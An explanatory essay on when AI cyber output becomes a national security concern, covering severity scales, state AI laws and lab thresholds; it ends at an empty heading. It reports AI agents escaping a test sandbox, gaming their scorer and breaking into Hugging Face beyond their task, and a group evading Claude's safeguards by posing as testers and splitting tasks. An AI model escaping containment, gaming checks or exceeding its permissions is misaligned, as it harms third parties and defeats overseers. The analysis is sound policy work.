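# When an AI Model's Cyber Output Becomes a National Security Concern

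## The kinds of cyber output and the question they raise

Large AI models can read and write software, so they can also find weaknesses in it, write code that exploits them and, when given access to tools, break into computer systems on their own. "Output" here means anything a model produces, including text, code, reported findings and actions taken through tools. Most cyber output is routine security work, such as explaining to a developer why a login page is unsafe or helping a bank's security team test its own network. In 2026, a small part of it led governments to restrict some models and warn the public about discoveries from AI laboratories. The hard question is which outputs are a matter for the state, and by what test.

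### Flaws, exploits and intrusions

A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that could let someone break its security. NCSC's *Common cyber attacks* (2016), a white paper from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, sorts vulnerabilities into flaws, features and user error. A feature works as its designers intended, but an attacker can misuse it, as the Melissa worm misused Microsoft Office macros in 1999. Leaving a default password unchanged is user error. The definition in NIST's *vulnerability*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, also covers weak procedures, so an office that resets passwords for any confident caller has a vulnerability even if its software is sound. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability*, a reference page from a long-standing American centre for handling software flaws, describes impacts ranging from access to someone's private data to physical damage and bodily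 injury. Someone told only that a model "found a vulnerability" therefore knows very little about the kind of weakness it found or the harm that could result.

An exploit is code, or a procedure, that makes use of a vulnerability. A patch is the vendor's repair. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the people who could fix it, so no patch exists. In 2016 the NCSC put the market price of one at hundreds of thousands of pounds. A zero-day loses that value after defenders notice it in use. Other attackers then build reusable versions of the attack, sometimes within days, and an attack that once took a specialist becomes a tool anyone can download. A patch protects only the machines whose owners install it. It also helps attackers a little, since they can compare the old code with the new to see what the vendor changed.

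An intrusion usually takes several steps, which the NCSC groups into four stages: survey, delivery, breach and affect. An attacker might read the staff's LinkedIn pages and scan the company's network for outdated programs (survey), then email an employee an infected attachment (delivery). The attachment exploits a flaw in the word processor and gives the attacker control of one computer (breach). From there the attacker works towards an administrator's account, and copies files, moves money or wipes machines (affect).

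A model can help with one of these steps or carry out the whole sequence, which require different abilities. Golden Gate Institute's *AI Capability Levels* separates narrow technical skills, such as finding a flaw or building an exploit, from broad agentic ones, such as choosing whom to attack. Narrow tasks have a clear goal and sign of success, while broad tasks are open-ended and require the model to handle a messy environment and many kinds of information.

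### Why the same output serves both sides

Nearly all of this is dual use, meaning it works for both defence and attack. A programmer repairing a flaw has to know where it is and what input triggers it, and an attacker needs the same two facts. A working exploit proves to a vendor that the flaw is real, and running it again after the repair shows whether the patch works. Companies pay specialists, called penetration testers, to break into their networks for the same reasons. The NCSC pointed out a decade ago that attackers also use the testers' tools, because those tools scan for publicly known weaknesses.

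AI models raise the same problem. In *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to a US House subcommittee, Meserole (2026) called the cyber capabilities of general-purpose models "inherently dual-use". He runs the Frontier Model Forum, which is supported by the large AI developers, and they have an interest in continuing to sell these capabilities. But the point doesn't depend on his word, because it follows from what repairing a software flaw requires.

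The overlap is widest in finding and proving flaws, and it shrinks towards the end of an intrusion. Few defenders need working ransomware, the software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. An attacker may also need only one exploit and one neglected machine, while a defender has to get the patch onto every machine. The main concern in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, is that if defenders keep working at human speed, attackers with AI will find and exploit flaws faster than anyone can write and install the patches.

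### Capability, output, recipient, consequence

Suppose a model writes a working exploit for a flaw in a hospital's scheduling software. The hospital's security contractor might use it to persuade the board that the software needs an urgent update, but a criminal could use identical code to lock the patient records.

So there are four things to judge, and they need separate judgements:

- capability: what the model is able to do
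- output: what it produced on this occasion
- recipient: who got it
- consequence: what happened next

Most rules address only one of these. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which is a judgement about capability. It had to decide separately who should get the model. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), the company still planned a broad release, but would at first give the strongest cyber abilities only to trusted testers.

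A rule about who may use a model also does not settle which of its outputs are dangerous. When the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models in June 2026, the ban applied regardless of what they wanted to ask. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department's letter targeted the models themselves and did not mention individual outputs. A later letter, which Tech Policy Press quotes, dropped the licence requirement on one of the two, Mythos 5, for a list of named entities and their foreign employees. This changed who could use the model but did not address what it might produce for them. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, writing in Lawfare, thought the government wanted to control certain categories of dangerous output as well as the models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. In his view, whether concern about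 those outputs could justify shutting out every foreign user depended on whether Anthropic's filters worked, because working filters would let the company block the dangerous answers and allow the rest.

Filters also have a gap, because they work on the request and the answer, which usually don't reveal what the user will do afterwards. Criminal hacking law applies to the break-in itself and treats an intruder who guessed a password much like one who had help from a frontier model, but it mostly takes effect after the damage is done.

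The four are easiest to tell apart when a person has to read the output and then use it. When a model acts through tools, the output and its consequence occur together, and there may be no recipient. In July 2026, models from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, in a hack that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described as inadvertent. Nobody had to receive exploit code for that to happen, so a rule about who may receive it would not have prevented the hack.

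### What makes something a national security concern

A national security concern is a matter that warrants action by a state's security bodies, beyond what the model's provider, the software vendor or the police would do. In the United States, those bodies include the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign signals intelligence and helps protect government systems.

The action can be as mild as advice or as drastic as a ban. In October 2026, for example, the NSA (2026) advised organisations to install critical patches for PHP, a programming language that runs on web servers, and cited the language's wide use as the reason for concern. The key word in the definition is "warrants". An agency's action is some evidence of a real concern, but agencies can misjudge or fail to act when they should.

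People often confuse whether an output is a national security concern with whether it is harmful, illegal, or against the provider's policy. Each of the last three can be true without giving the state's security bodies any reason to step in.

Meserole reports that relatively unskilled criminals have used AI to write ransomware, which they then sold. If that ransomware locks the files of a single dental practice, the practice suffers a real loss, but the police and a security firm can deal with it.

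Illegality is no better a guide. Someone who uses a model to help guess a former partner's email password, and then logs in, has committed a crime in most countries, but no intelligence agency needs to know about it.

Providers' policies forbid much that is harmless. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) acknowledged that many users found the cyber safeguards on its Fable 5 model overly broad. A student who rewords a blocked question until the model explains a ten-year-old flaw may have broken the provider's terms, which is a matter for the provider to handle.

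AI output can also become a national security concern without any reported harm. Researchers testing their own companies' unreleased models found the weaknesses in cryptography that prompted an official warning in December 2026, according to a joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI (Anthropic, 2026). That is ordinary research, and no report has linked it to any victim. The US agencies said that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to *Feds*, a news report by Matishak and Martin (2026). They still thought the matter serious enough for the state to act. A test based only on harm already done, a crime or a breach of terms would have missed it.

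### Five test cases

Any proposed criterion has to produce sensible results for very different kinds of output. Five examples, lettered A to E, cover most of those kinds.

Case A is an explanation of a published flaw. It covers what is wrong in the code, which versions contain the flaw, and what an attacker could do with it. Material of this kind is plentiful. The US National Vulnerability Database gained nearly 8,000 entries in the year before the NCSC paper came out in 2016. By Anthropic's account, the demonstration it reviewed after the June order belongs near this end of the range, since it found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known.

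Case B is a working exploit for a flaw that the vendor has already patched. It works only on machines without the patch, so its danger depends almost entirely on how many of those machines remain and who runs them. Meserole worries most about small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government, which often have weak defences and old systems. Skilled attackers may once have thought these operators not worth the effort, but automation reduces the effort required.

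Case C is a zero-day (an unpatched flaw) in widely used software, together with code that proves it. AI systems were already producing findings of this sort in 2025. Meserole cites researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who used that spring's leading models to find 15 zero-days in open-source projects, and a Google agent named Big Sleep, which had found roughly 20 by the end of the summer. Once the vendor issues a patch, the same code becomes a case B.

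In Case D, the model itself breaks into a hardened network, meaning one that its owners patch, monitor and defend to a high standard. The output is a long series of actions, none of which need look remarkable on its own. Two pieces of evidence suggest that this case is more than hypothetical, though the first comes from a simulation and the second is second-hand. Meserole told the subcommittee that a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved a complex cyber range (a simulated network in which testers can attack safely) built by the UK AI Security Institute. CSIS also relays a report that Anthropic's Mythos proved able to breach the US government's most sensitive classified systems in a matter of "hours".

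Case E is a mathematical weakness in cryptography now in use. Cryptographic methods keep data secret and prove who sent a message. Thousands of products may use the same method, so no single vendor can patch a flaw in its mathematics, and everyone who relies on it has to switch to another. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December are of this type. Because the cryptography must be in use, Case E excludes a good deal of serious work. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and another on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Both were substantial research advances, but neither affected any system in production.

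The letters do not rank the cases. Code from case B that criminals use against a region's water utilities could hurt far more people than a case C discovery that is reported straight to the vendor. The five also differ in form: A is text, B is code, C is a discovery with code attached, D is conduct, and E is knowledge that would fit on a few sheets of paper. A criterion designed for code may not obviously apply to D or E.

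### Why the question became practical in 2026

Until recently, cases C to E appeared mostly in forecasts. In May 2025, the Golden Gate Institute wrote that AI that could reliably carry out long, goal-directed work did not yet exist, at least not at a level that would have a major impact on cybersecurity. In June 2026, Meserole told Congress that frontier agents were performing complex security tasks on their own, including discovering new vulnerabilities.

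He also argued that nobody should have been surprised. In early 2025, a group of researchers predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, would reach 87% by early 2026. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of that year, and Mythos later scored 93%. The forecast held up well, though a coding test measures hacking skill only indirectly. He also cited the zero-days AI has found since 2024, which are more direct evidence of that skill.

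In a joint statement that CyberScoop reported in June, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) predicted that hacking capabilities like those of the newest models would be broadly available within the year, whatever the companies did to restrict them. The statement cited no classified evidence for this prediction, so outsiders have to take it as an informed guess.

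Governments acted before they knew whether the guess was right. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Fortune (2026) reported. On 2 December, the NSA (2026) urged operators of the most sensitive US government systems to move to new cryptography faster, after AI companies disclosed discoveries that affect some of the methods now in use. Unlike the June order, the December warning was about particular findings and did not restrict any model.

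## Judging by harm, target and attacker

Governments were grading cyber incidents long before language models could cause them. They grade each incident by how much damage it does, whom it hits and, less consistently, who is behind it. These factors work fairly well once an attack has happened, but they are hard to apply to AI output because a model produces it before anyone knows most of the facts needed to assess them.

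### The American and British scales

The United States adopted its scale in July 2016, along with a presidential order on how federal agencies respond to cyber attacks. That order, the White House's *Presidential Policy Directive* (2016), or PPD-41, defines a "significant cyber incident" as one likely to cause "demonstrable harm" to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. Related incidents can qualify together even if none would alone.

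The scale runs from level 0 to level 5, and incidents at level 3 or above count as significant, according to Cyber Defense Magazine. Britain's NCSC uses 1 for its worst category and calls incidents in categories 1 to 3 nationally significant. The rows below match the scales by rank only.

| United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|
| Level 5, emergency: imminent threat to large-scale critical services, government stability or lives | Category 1, national emergency: sustained disruption of essential services or damage to national security, with severe consequences or deaths |
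| Level 4, severe: significant harm likely | Category 2, highly significant: serious impact on central government, essential services, much of the population or the economy |
| Level 3, high: demonstrable harm likely | Category 3, significant: serious impact on a large organisation or local government, or considerable risk to central government or essential services |
| Level 2, medium: harm possible | Category 4, substantial: serious impact on a medium-sized organisation, or considerable risk to a large one |
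| Level 1, low: harm unlikely | Category 5, moderate: serious impact on a small organisation, or considerable risk to a medium-sized one |
| Level 0, baseline: trivial or unconfirmed event | Category 6, localised: an attack on an individual, or early signs of activity against a smaller organisation |

The British categories depend mostly on the victim. The same ransomware counts as a category 6 incident if it hits one person's laptop and a category 2 incident if it cripples central government. The American levels depend on the kind of harm and how likely it is. Neither scale rates an incident as more severe just because a foreign state carried it out.

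The attacker does matter elsewhere in the American system. PPD-41 puts the Justice Department, acting through the FBI, in charge of pursuing culprits because significant incidents "will often involve at least the possibility of a nation-state actor". The accompanying chart also lists intended consequences, from nuisance to physical damage. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has a more detailed scoring method that gives some weight to the type of attacker.

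PPD-41's definition of a "cyber incident" can include a vulnerability that someone could exploit, even if nobody has. If a model finds a zero-day (case C) or a weakness in cryptography (case E), the discovery could therefore be rated on the scale before there is any victim.

The directive still appears to apply. CISA was working from it when it drafted a new national response plan in December 2024, and the "frozen in time" notice on the archived copy refers to the Obama White House's website. Congress also put nearly the same definition into a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, so that definition would remain in law if a president withdrew the directive.

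A bigger problem is that the scale leaves a lot to judgement. CISSM's *Categorizing and Assessing the Severity of Disruptive Cyber Events* (2019), a brief from a University of Maryland research centre, faulted PPD-41 for giving officials no standard way to place an incident on the scale. The difference between levels 2 and 3 is roughly the difference between "may" and "is likely to", so two competent officials could easily disagree about which level applies.

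An early example also shows how much a grade can depend on what happens later. Nathaniel Gleicher, who had worked on cybersecurity policy at the White House, told Federal Times (2016) that the theft and leak of the Democratic National Committee's emails would probably rate level 3. Much of the damage was to public confidence and came from the leak. The case for level 3 would have been weaker based on the theft alone.

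### Fifty casualties or a billion dollars

State AI laws in the US replace some of this judgement with numbers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to one of two results:

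- death or serious injury for more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to property, or loss of it.

The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things. The first is giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and the second is evading the control of its developer or user. The third covers a cyberattack that the model carries out "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", as well as conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

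The law treats help with weapons and help with hacking differently. Suppose a man asks a model for attack code, checks it, and uses it to cut the power to a city in winter. More than 50 people might die, but the cyber clause wouldn't obviously apply, because a human directed the attack. If he had asked for expert help with a nerve agent instead, the weapons clause would cover it. Of the five test cases, only case D, in which the model itself breaks into a network, clearly fits the cyber clause. A separate exclusion for publicly accessible information narrows the law further.

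The single-incident rule could also exclude harm spread across many victims. If criminals used one model's exploit to cause $2 million of damage at each of a thousand clinics, the total would be $2 billion, but a developer could argue that these were a thousand separate incidents, each far below the threshold. Under PPD-41, officials could count the damage together if the incidents were related.

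Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the 2026 amendments brought the Act into line with California's law. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes the final text, which has the same thresholds as California's law, 50 people and $1 billion, and a similar clause on cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight.

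The clearest difference is the deadline for reporting a "critical safety incident". Developers will have 72 hours in New York, while in California they have 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Both states exempt the reports from their public records laws. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares it with the other two.

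These thresholds determine only what a company must assess and report, and would be a poor guide to when intelligence or defence agencies should act. A cyberattack that killed 40 people in a hospital would be a national security concern on almost any view. So would the theft of a weapons design, even if it killed nobody and damaged no property.

### When the three factors disagree

In May 2021, a criminal group named DarkSide broke into the office network of Colonial Pipeline, whose pipes carried nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The group used a leaked password for an old remote-access account that had no second login check. Its ransomware hit office computers, and Colonial then shut down the pipeline in case the infection reached the controls. Drivers emptied filling stations across the Southeast, and the federal government issued an emergency declaration covering 17 states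 and Washington, DC. Colonial paid about $4.4 million in ransom. DarkSide said it only wanted money and did not mean to create problems for society.

A rule based on the attacker would have left the Colonial attack to the police, and so would one based on technique, since guessing or buying passwords is among the most ordinary ways to hack. The attack became a national matter because of its target. But even the target was less obvious than it seems in hindsight, because the intruders were in the company's office system and most of the disruption followed from the company's own precaution. SB 53's damage threshold would probably not have covered the attack either, because it counts deaths, serious injuries and property damage, and the main harm was a fuel shortage.

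In June 2017, Russian military intelligence hid destructive malware called NotPetya in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It looked like ransomware, but paying the ransom could not restore victims' files. The malware spread by itself, and it reached networks in other countries through companies that did business in Ukraine. It crippled many companies, including the Danish shipping company Maersk and the American drug maker Merck. The White House estimated the total damage at about $10 billion.

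Someone who knew only that the intended target was Ukraine might have thought the attack a minor concern for Denmark. The code's ability to spread was a better guide to the eventual harm than the attackers' aims. The code included an exploit that the NSA had developed and then lost control of. Microsoft had patched the flaw three months before the attack, so the exploit was already a case B when it did this damage. Knowing the attacker did not settle whether insurance covered the losses either. Merck's insurers refused to pay, arguing that NotPetya was a warlike act, and a New Jersey appeals court ruled against them in 2023.

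The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 is the reverse of Colonial, with a state attacker and, as far as anyone has shown, limited harm. Anthropic said with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group succeeded in a small number of cases. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, and humans made perhaps four to six key decisions per campaign. The group relied overwhelmingly on common, openly available testing tools. It got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a security firm and splitting the attack into small, innocent-looking tasks.

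Outside researchers were sceptical. The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont and others complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces, such as network addresses, that defenders could use to check the account or look for the same intruders. Some doubted that hackers could get useful work from Claude at such high rates when it often frustrated other users. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people to get open models regulated out of existence. Anthropic also corrected a claim about how fast the requests came, and conceded in its report that Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as a secret discovery.

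If Anthropic identified the group correctly, the campaign was a national security concern regardless of how skilled the hacking was, because catching foreign spies is a job for a state's security agencies. But the concern came from who sent the requests, since a penetration tester could have sent many of the same ones and received the same answers.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

All three of those attacks had a human attacker. In July 2026, AI agents (models that use software tools to work through a task on their own) broke into Hugging Face without any human telling them to.

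The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking so the results would show the models' full abilities. It ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated environments with no open route to the internet. The agents could still fetch software packages from a shared internal service, and they used that service to get out.

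Warning signs had appeared in May, when agents in training began leaving notes for one another on the package service. By 26 May, some had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. In late June, agents took administrator control of it. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the problems it knew about, and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

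The agents set up a new message board the next day. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, which evaluates AI models, counted about 1,200 agents on it and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents later joined the attack. Many had started looking for a way to cheat because their tasks were impossible. They had mistakenly been assigned flaws to exploit that could not give them control of the target.

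Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task. But they assumed the scoring system would also check how they had obtained it, so hundreds of them began looking for ways to fool the scorer or alter their own records. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never built that check.

The search led the agents to Hugging Face, which they inferred might hold material about the test. On 10 July, one agent found 14 users' login credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents combined exposed credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They ran commands on 41 of the server processes that handle its datasets, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure, and downloaded four private code repositories. According to OpenAI, they went from a single process to control across several groups of machines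 in under 13 hours.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing who was responsible. It announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's investigation began only on 19 July, after an alarm about agents attacking its own systems. The investigation found the link with Hugging Face a day later, and OpenAI made it public on 21 July.

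METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers, and that they joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned task. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI supplied the data and could redact the report, though METR said that the report notes any removal important to its conclusions. The sequence of events is well documented, but nearly all of the evidence about motive comes from OpenAI's own records.

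California gives a harsher account. The state Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices at issue. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

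No official grade for the incident on these scales is public. Hugging Face lost control of important systems for more than two days, but nobody has reported an injury or a failure of essential services, so level 2 seems a reasonable guess. Another of California's allegations might rate higher, because the state says OpenAI's agents also got into foreign government databases holding sensitive health information, and PPD-41's list includes harm to foreign relations.

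The break-in fell far short of SB 53's damage threshold. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had no duty to report it, partly because the law excludes this kind of safety evaluation. The law's text is less clear. A critical safety incident can also be a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. The exclusion covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", whereas ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking. METR found falsified commands in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. It is debatable whether that amounts to subverting OpenAI's monitoring and whether it raised catastrophic risk enough to qualify.

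### An attack that nobody intended

Other companies had the same problem as OpenAI. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to conceal what they had done. CNN and The Indian Express reported that models from Meta and Google had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

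A criterion based on the attacker works poorly in all of these cases. KQED asked Hamza Chaudhry, who works on AI and national security at the Future of Life Institute, to imagine that a foreign state had done what OpenAI's agents did. "We would likely call this a dangerous act of cyber-espionage," he replied, and he expected an indictment or sanctions to follow, even though the actions and the access would have been the same.

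Some of that difference in treatment makes sense. A foreign intelligence service would probably try to keep its access and use it again, whereas the agents were trying to pass a test. The threat of prison or sanctions might also deter a human attacker, but not a model. But the agents' lack of hostile intent did not make Hugging Face's systems any safer while they were inside. The agents also placed some stolen material, encrypted, in public storage. Someone with worse motives might have found a use for that access.

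One response is to put the developer in the attacker's place, which is roughly what California's suit does. This identifies someone who can pay penalties and change the testing. But it also makes the matter one of carelessness, which courts and regulators routinely handle, so it doesn't explain when the security services should get involved.

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* instead allows the model itself to count as the actor. It describes every actor as partway up a ladder towards a specified harm, with AI supplying some of the missing rungs. A criminal gang, for example, might have money and targets but lack the skill to write exploits. At Hugging Face, the models completed much of the process on their own. This approach works even when the actor has no intent, because it measures what an actor can achieve. For an autonomous model, though, it becomes mostly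 a test of capability and leaves out the attacker's identity and motives.

### What is unknown when the output appears

Like the user's intent, the target, attacker and eventual harm may be unknown when a model writes an exploit. The code usually shows which software it works on, but not necessarily who will be attacked. The user may lie about who they are, as the group in Anthropic's espionage case did. Even after an attack, the culprit can be hard to identify. Hugging Face announced its breach four days before anyone connected it to OpenAI. The harm may also depend on later decisions, such as Colonial's decision to close its pipeline.

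SB 53 addresses this by referring to "foreseeable" risk, which requires a developer to make a forecast. For some outputs, a forecast is realistic. With a case B exploit, analysts can estimate how many machines still lack the patch and whether hospitals or water companies run them. They can also check whether the code spreads by itself, which would have been a better warning of the harm NotPetya caused than its intended target was. A zero-day in a program that half the world's servers use could do more harm than one in a niche photo editor, whoever ends up with it. These estimates cover possible harm and likely classes of target but provide little information about the attacker.

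When the model itself carries out an intrusion, the record of its actions shows the target while the attack is going on. That helps only if someone reads the record and understands it. When OpenAI's staff traced the alarm of 27 June to the agents and their message board, they had no reported victim and no sign of an attack on Hugging Face. A severity scale would probably have put the incident at level 0 or 1. Two weeks later, the agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

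## The capability thresholds that AI laboratories set

A developer usually can't tell from an exploit who will use it, but the developer can test in advance how well its model writes exploits. The large AI laboratories have built their safety policies on such tests. They compare a new model's results with a capability threshold, a stated level of ability that triggers extra tests, safeguards or restrictions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published such policies.

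Timing is the main reason to judge the model rather than its individual answers. A laboratory can delay a model's release for as long as it likes, but it has only seconds to judge an answer. Safeguards can also take weeks to build and test, so they have to be ready before the first dangerous request arrives. A single answer can also be misleading. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a user can combine steps the company's rules allow, spread over several sessions and accounts, into an attack. The group that misused Claude Code in 2025 split up its work in much the same way.

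A model's classification reveals little about how dangerous a particular output is. A model above the top threshold can be used to explain a ten-year-old flaw to a student. Models below it can do serious damage, as when models that OpenAI had not put in its top category broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI first used that category in September 2026, for Astra, which took no part in the break-in.

### Compute, capability, risk and outcome

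The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares four ways a developer can define a threshold. The Forum is the industry body that Meserole runs, so the paper is the companies' own account of where they agree.

A compute threshold is a limit on the number of operations used to train a model. California's SB 53, for example, applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. This kind of threshold is the easiest to measure, but more compute doesn't always make a model more dangerous. A smaller model trained heavily on security work might be better at hacking than a larger one.

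A risk threshold sets the highest acceptable chance of a given harm, such as a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an attack that costs more than $1 billion. The chance of harm is what people care about, but nobody knows how to estimate it reliably for a model that the public has never used.

An outcome threshold describes a particular disaster, and the developer assesses how much the model would help cause it. This ties the test to real harm, but the developer has to think of the right scenarios and reproduce them realistically.

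Most members of the Forum have chosen capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. They are a compromise, since capability is a better guide to danger than compute and easier to measure than risk. The Forum also suggests a mixed approach, in which a developer uses compute to decide which models to examine and then checks whether each is materially more capable than a reference model.

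### The wording, company by company

According to the Forum, its members have converged on two dangers. One is a model that greatly helps people with little expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks, and the other is a model that can carry out a whole attack by itself. The members still word these dangers quite differently. In the table, OpenAI's entries come from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The company was still using that document's definition of Critical in September 2026. The other entries are those the Forum recorded in January 2026.

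| Company | Level | What the model can do or cause |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", including by automatically finding and exploiting "operationally relevant" flaws, or by running whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets automatically |
| OpenAI | Critical | Builds working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" with no human help, or devises and executes "novel strategies" against hardened targets when given only a broad goal |
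| Anthropic | Cyber operations (no longer in its scaling policy) | Can "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", for example by finding new chains of zero-days or running large, stealthy intrusions |
| Google DeepMind | Cyber uplift level 1 | Gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Microsoft | High | Gives "meaningful uplift" to a "low-to-medium skilled actor" in highly disruptive or destructive attacks, including on critical infrastructure |
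| Microsoft | Critical | Gives "meaningful uplift" to a low-skilled actor in finding and exploiting major flaws, or lets a "well-resourced and expert actor" use new and effective strategies on hardened targets |
| Meta | Cyber 1 | Compromises a whole company-sized network that follows best security practice, automatically and from start to finish |
| Meta | Cyber 2 | Automatically finds and reliably exploits critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can find and patch them |
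| Meta | Cyber 3 | Causes widespread economic damage through large-scale fraud and scams |
| Amazon | Single threshold | Gives "material uplift", beyond public research and tools, that lets a "moderately skilled actor" find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation |

Meta's thresholds describe outcomes, while the other laboratories' thresholds describe capabilities. Microsoft also has two lower levels. An explanation of a published flaw (case A) fits its Low level, which covers models that can gather public information about threats but can't meaningfully plan or execute an attack.

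Anthropic has made the biggest change since January. It rewrote its policy in February, and the version in force from 8 July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. Anthropic still assesses the danger of cyber offence under a separate compliance framework, which it published to meet California's law.

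OpenAI also keeps a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for legal purposes. Its top cyber tier closely follows the Critical wording, and the tier below resembles High but refers to "small organizations" as the ones who benefit. The two documents differ much more in their harm thresholds. The *Frontier Governance Framework* closely follows SB 53's thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the Preparedness Framework defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. NotPetya, which caused about $10 billion in damage, would fall far short of the Preparedness Framework's threshold. OpenAI says its safeguards also address smaller harms, but a government that waited for harm on this scale would miss most of the attacks that states already treat as national emergencies.

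### Terms that leave room for disagreement

Several of the companies require uplift, the improvement in what people can do with the model, to be "significant", "meaningful" or "material", but they do not quantify these words. If a model cut the time a novice needed to build an exploit from forty days to ten, one company might call the uplift material and another might not. The Forum concedes that developers have to use their own judgement. Amazon specifies that the comparison is with public research and tools. Google DeepMind's wording is nearly circular, because it counts uplift as sufficient if it adds to expected severe harm, which is what a threshold should help a developer predict.

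The definition of the attacker's skill is just as loose. Amazon's example of a moderately skilled attacker is someone with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive hacking, but Microsoft might reasonably class the same person as low-skilled. The Forum also leaves open whether a model that helps ten thousand novices a little should count the same as one that helps a single group a lot.

Nearly every company treats the discovery of zero-days as a major marker. But zero-days range from a crash in an obscure photo editor to a way into every phone of a popular make, so companies add conditions. Amazon, for example, requires that they be "high-value". Meta requires that the model find the flaw before defenders do, which makes the classification depend partly on the defenders. If vendors used the same model first and patched the flaws it found, the model could drop below the threshold without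 having changed.

Whether an attack counts as automated also depends on the test. Companies have used both a strict test of "no human intervention" and a looser one that requires only that the attack be mostly automatic. The 2025 espionage campaign meets only the looser test, because Claude did most of the work but people still made a few key decisions.

OpenAI distinguishes "reasonably hardened" targets from "hardened" ones but offers no obvious way to tell them apart. Meta's examples of best practice are fully patching a network and requiring more than a password to log in. The old remote-access account at Colonial Pipeline would have failed that test. Most networks are harder to classify, and the Forum reports little agreement on what counts as best practice in security.

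### The same model, two classifications

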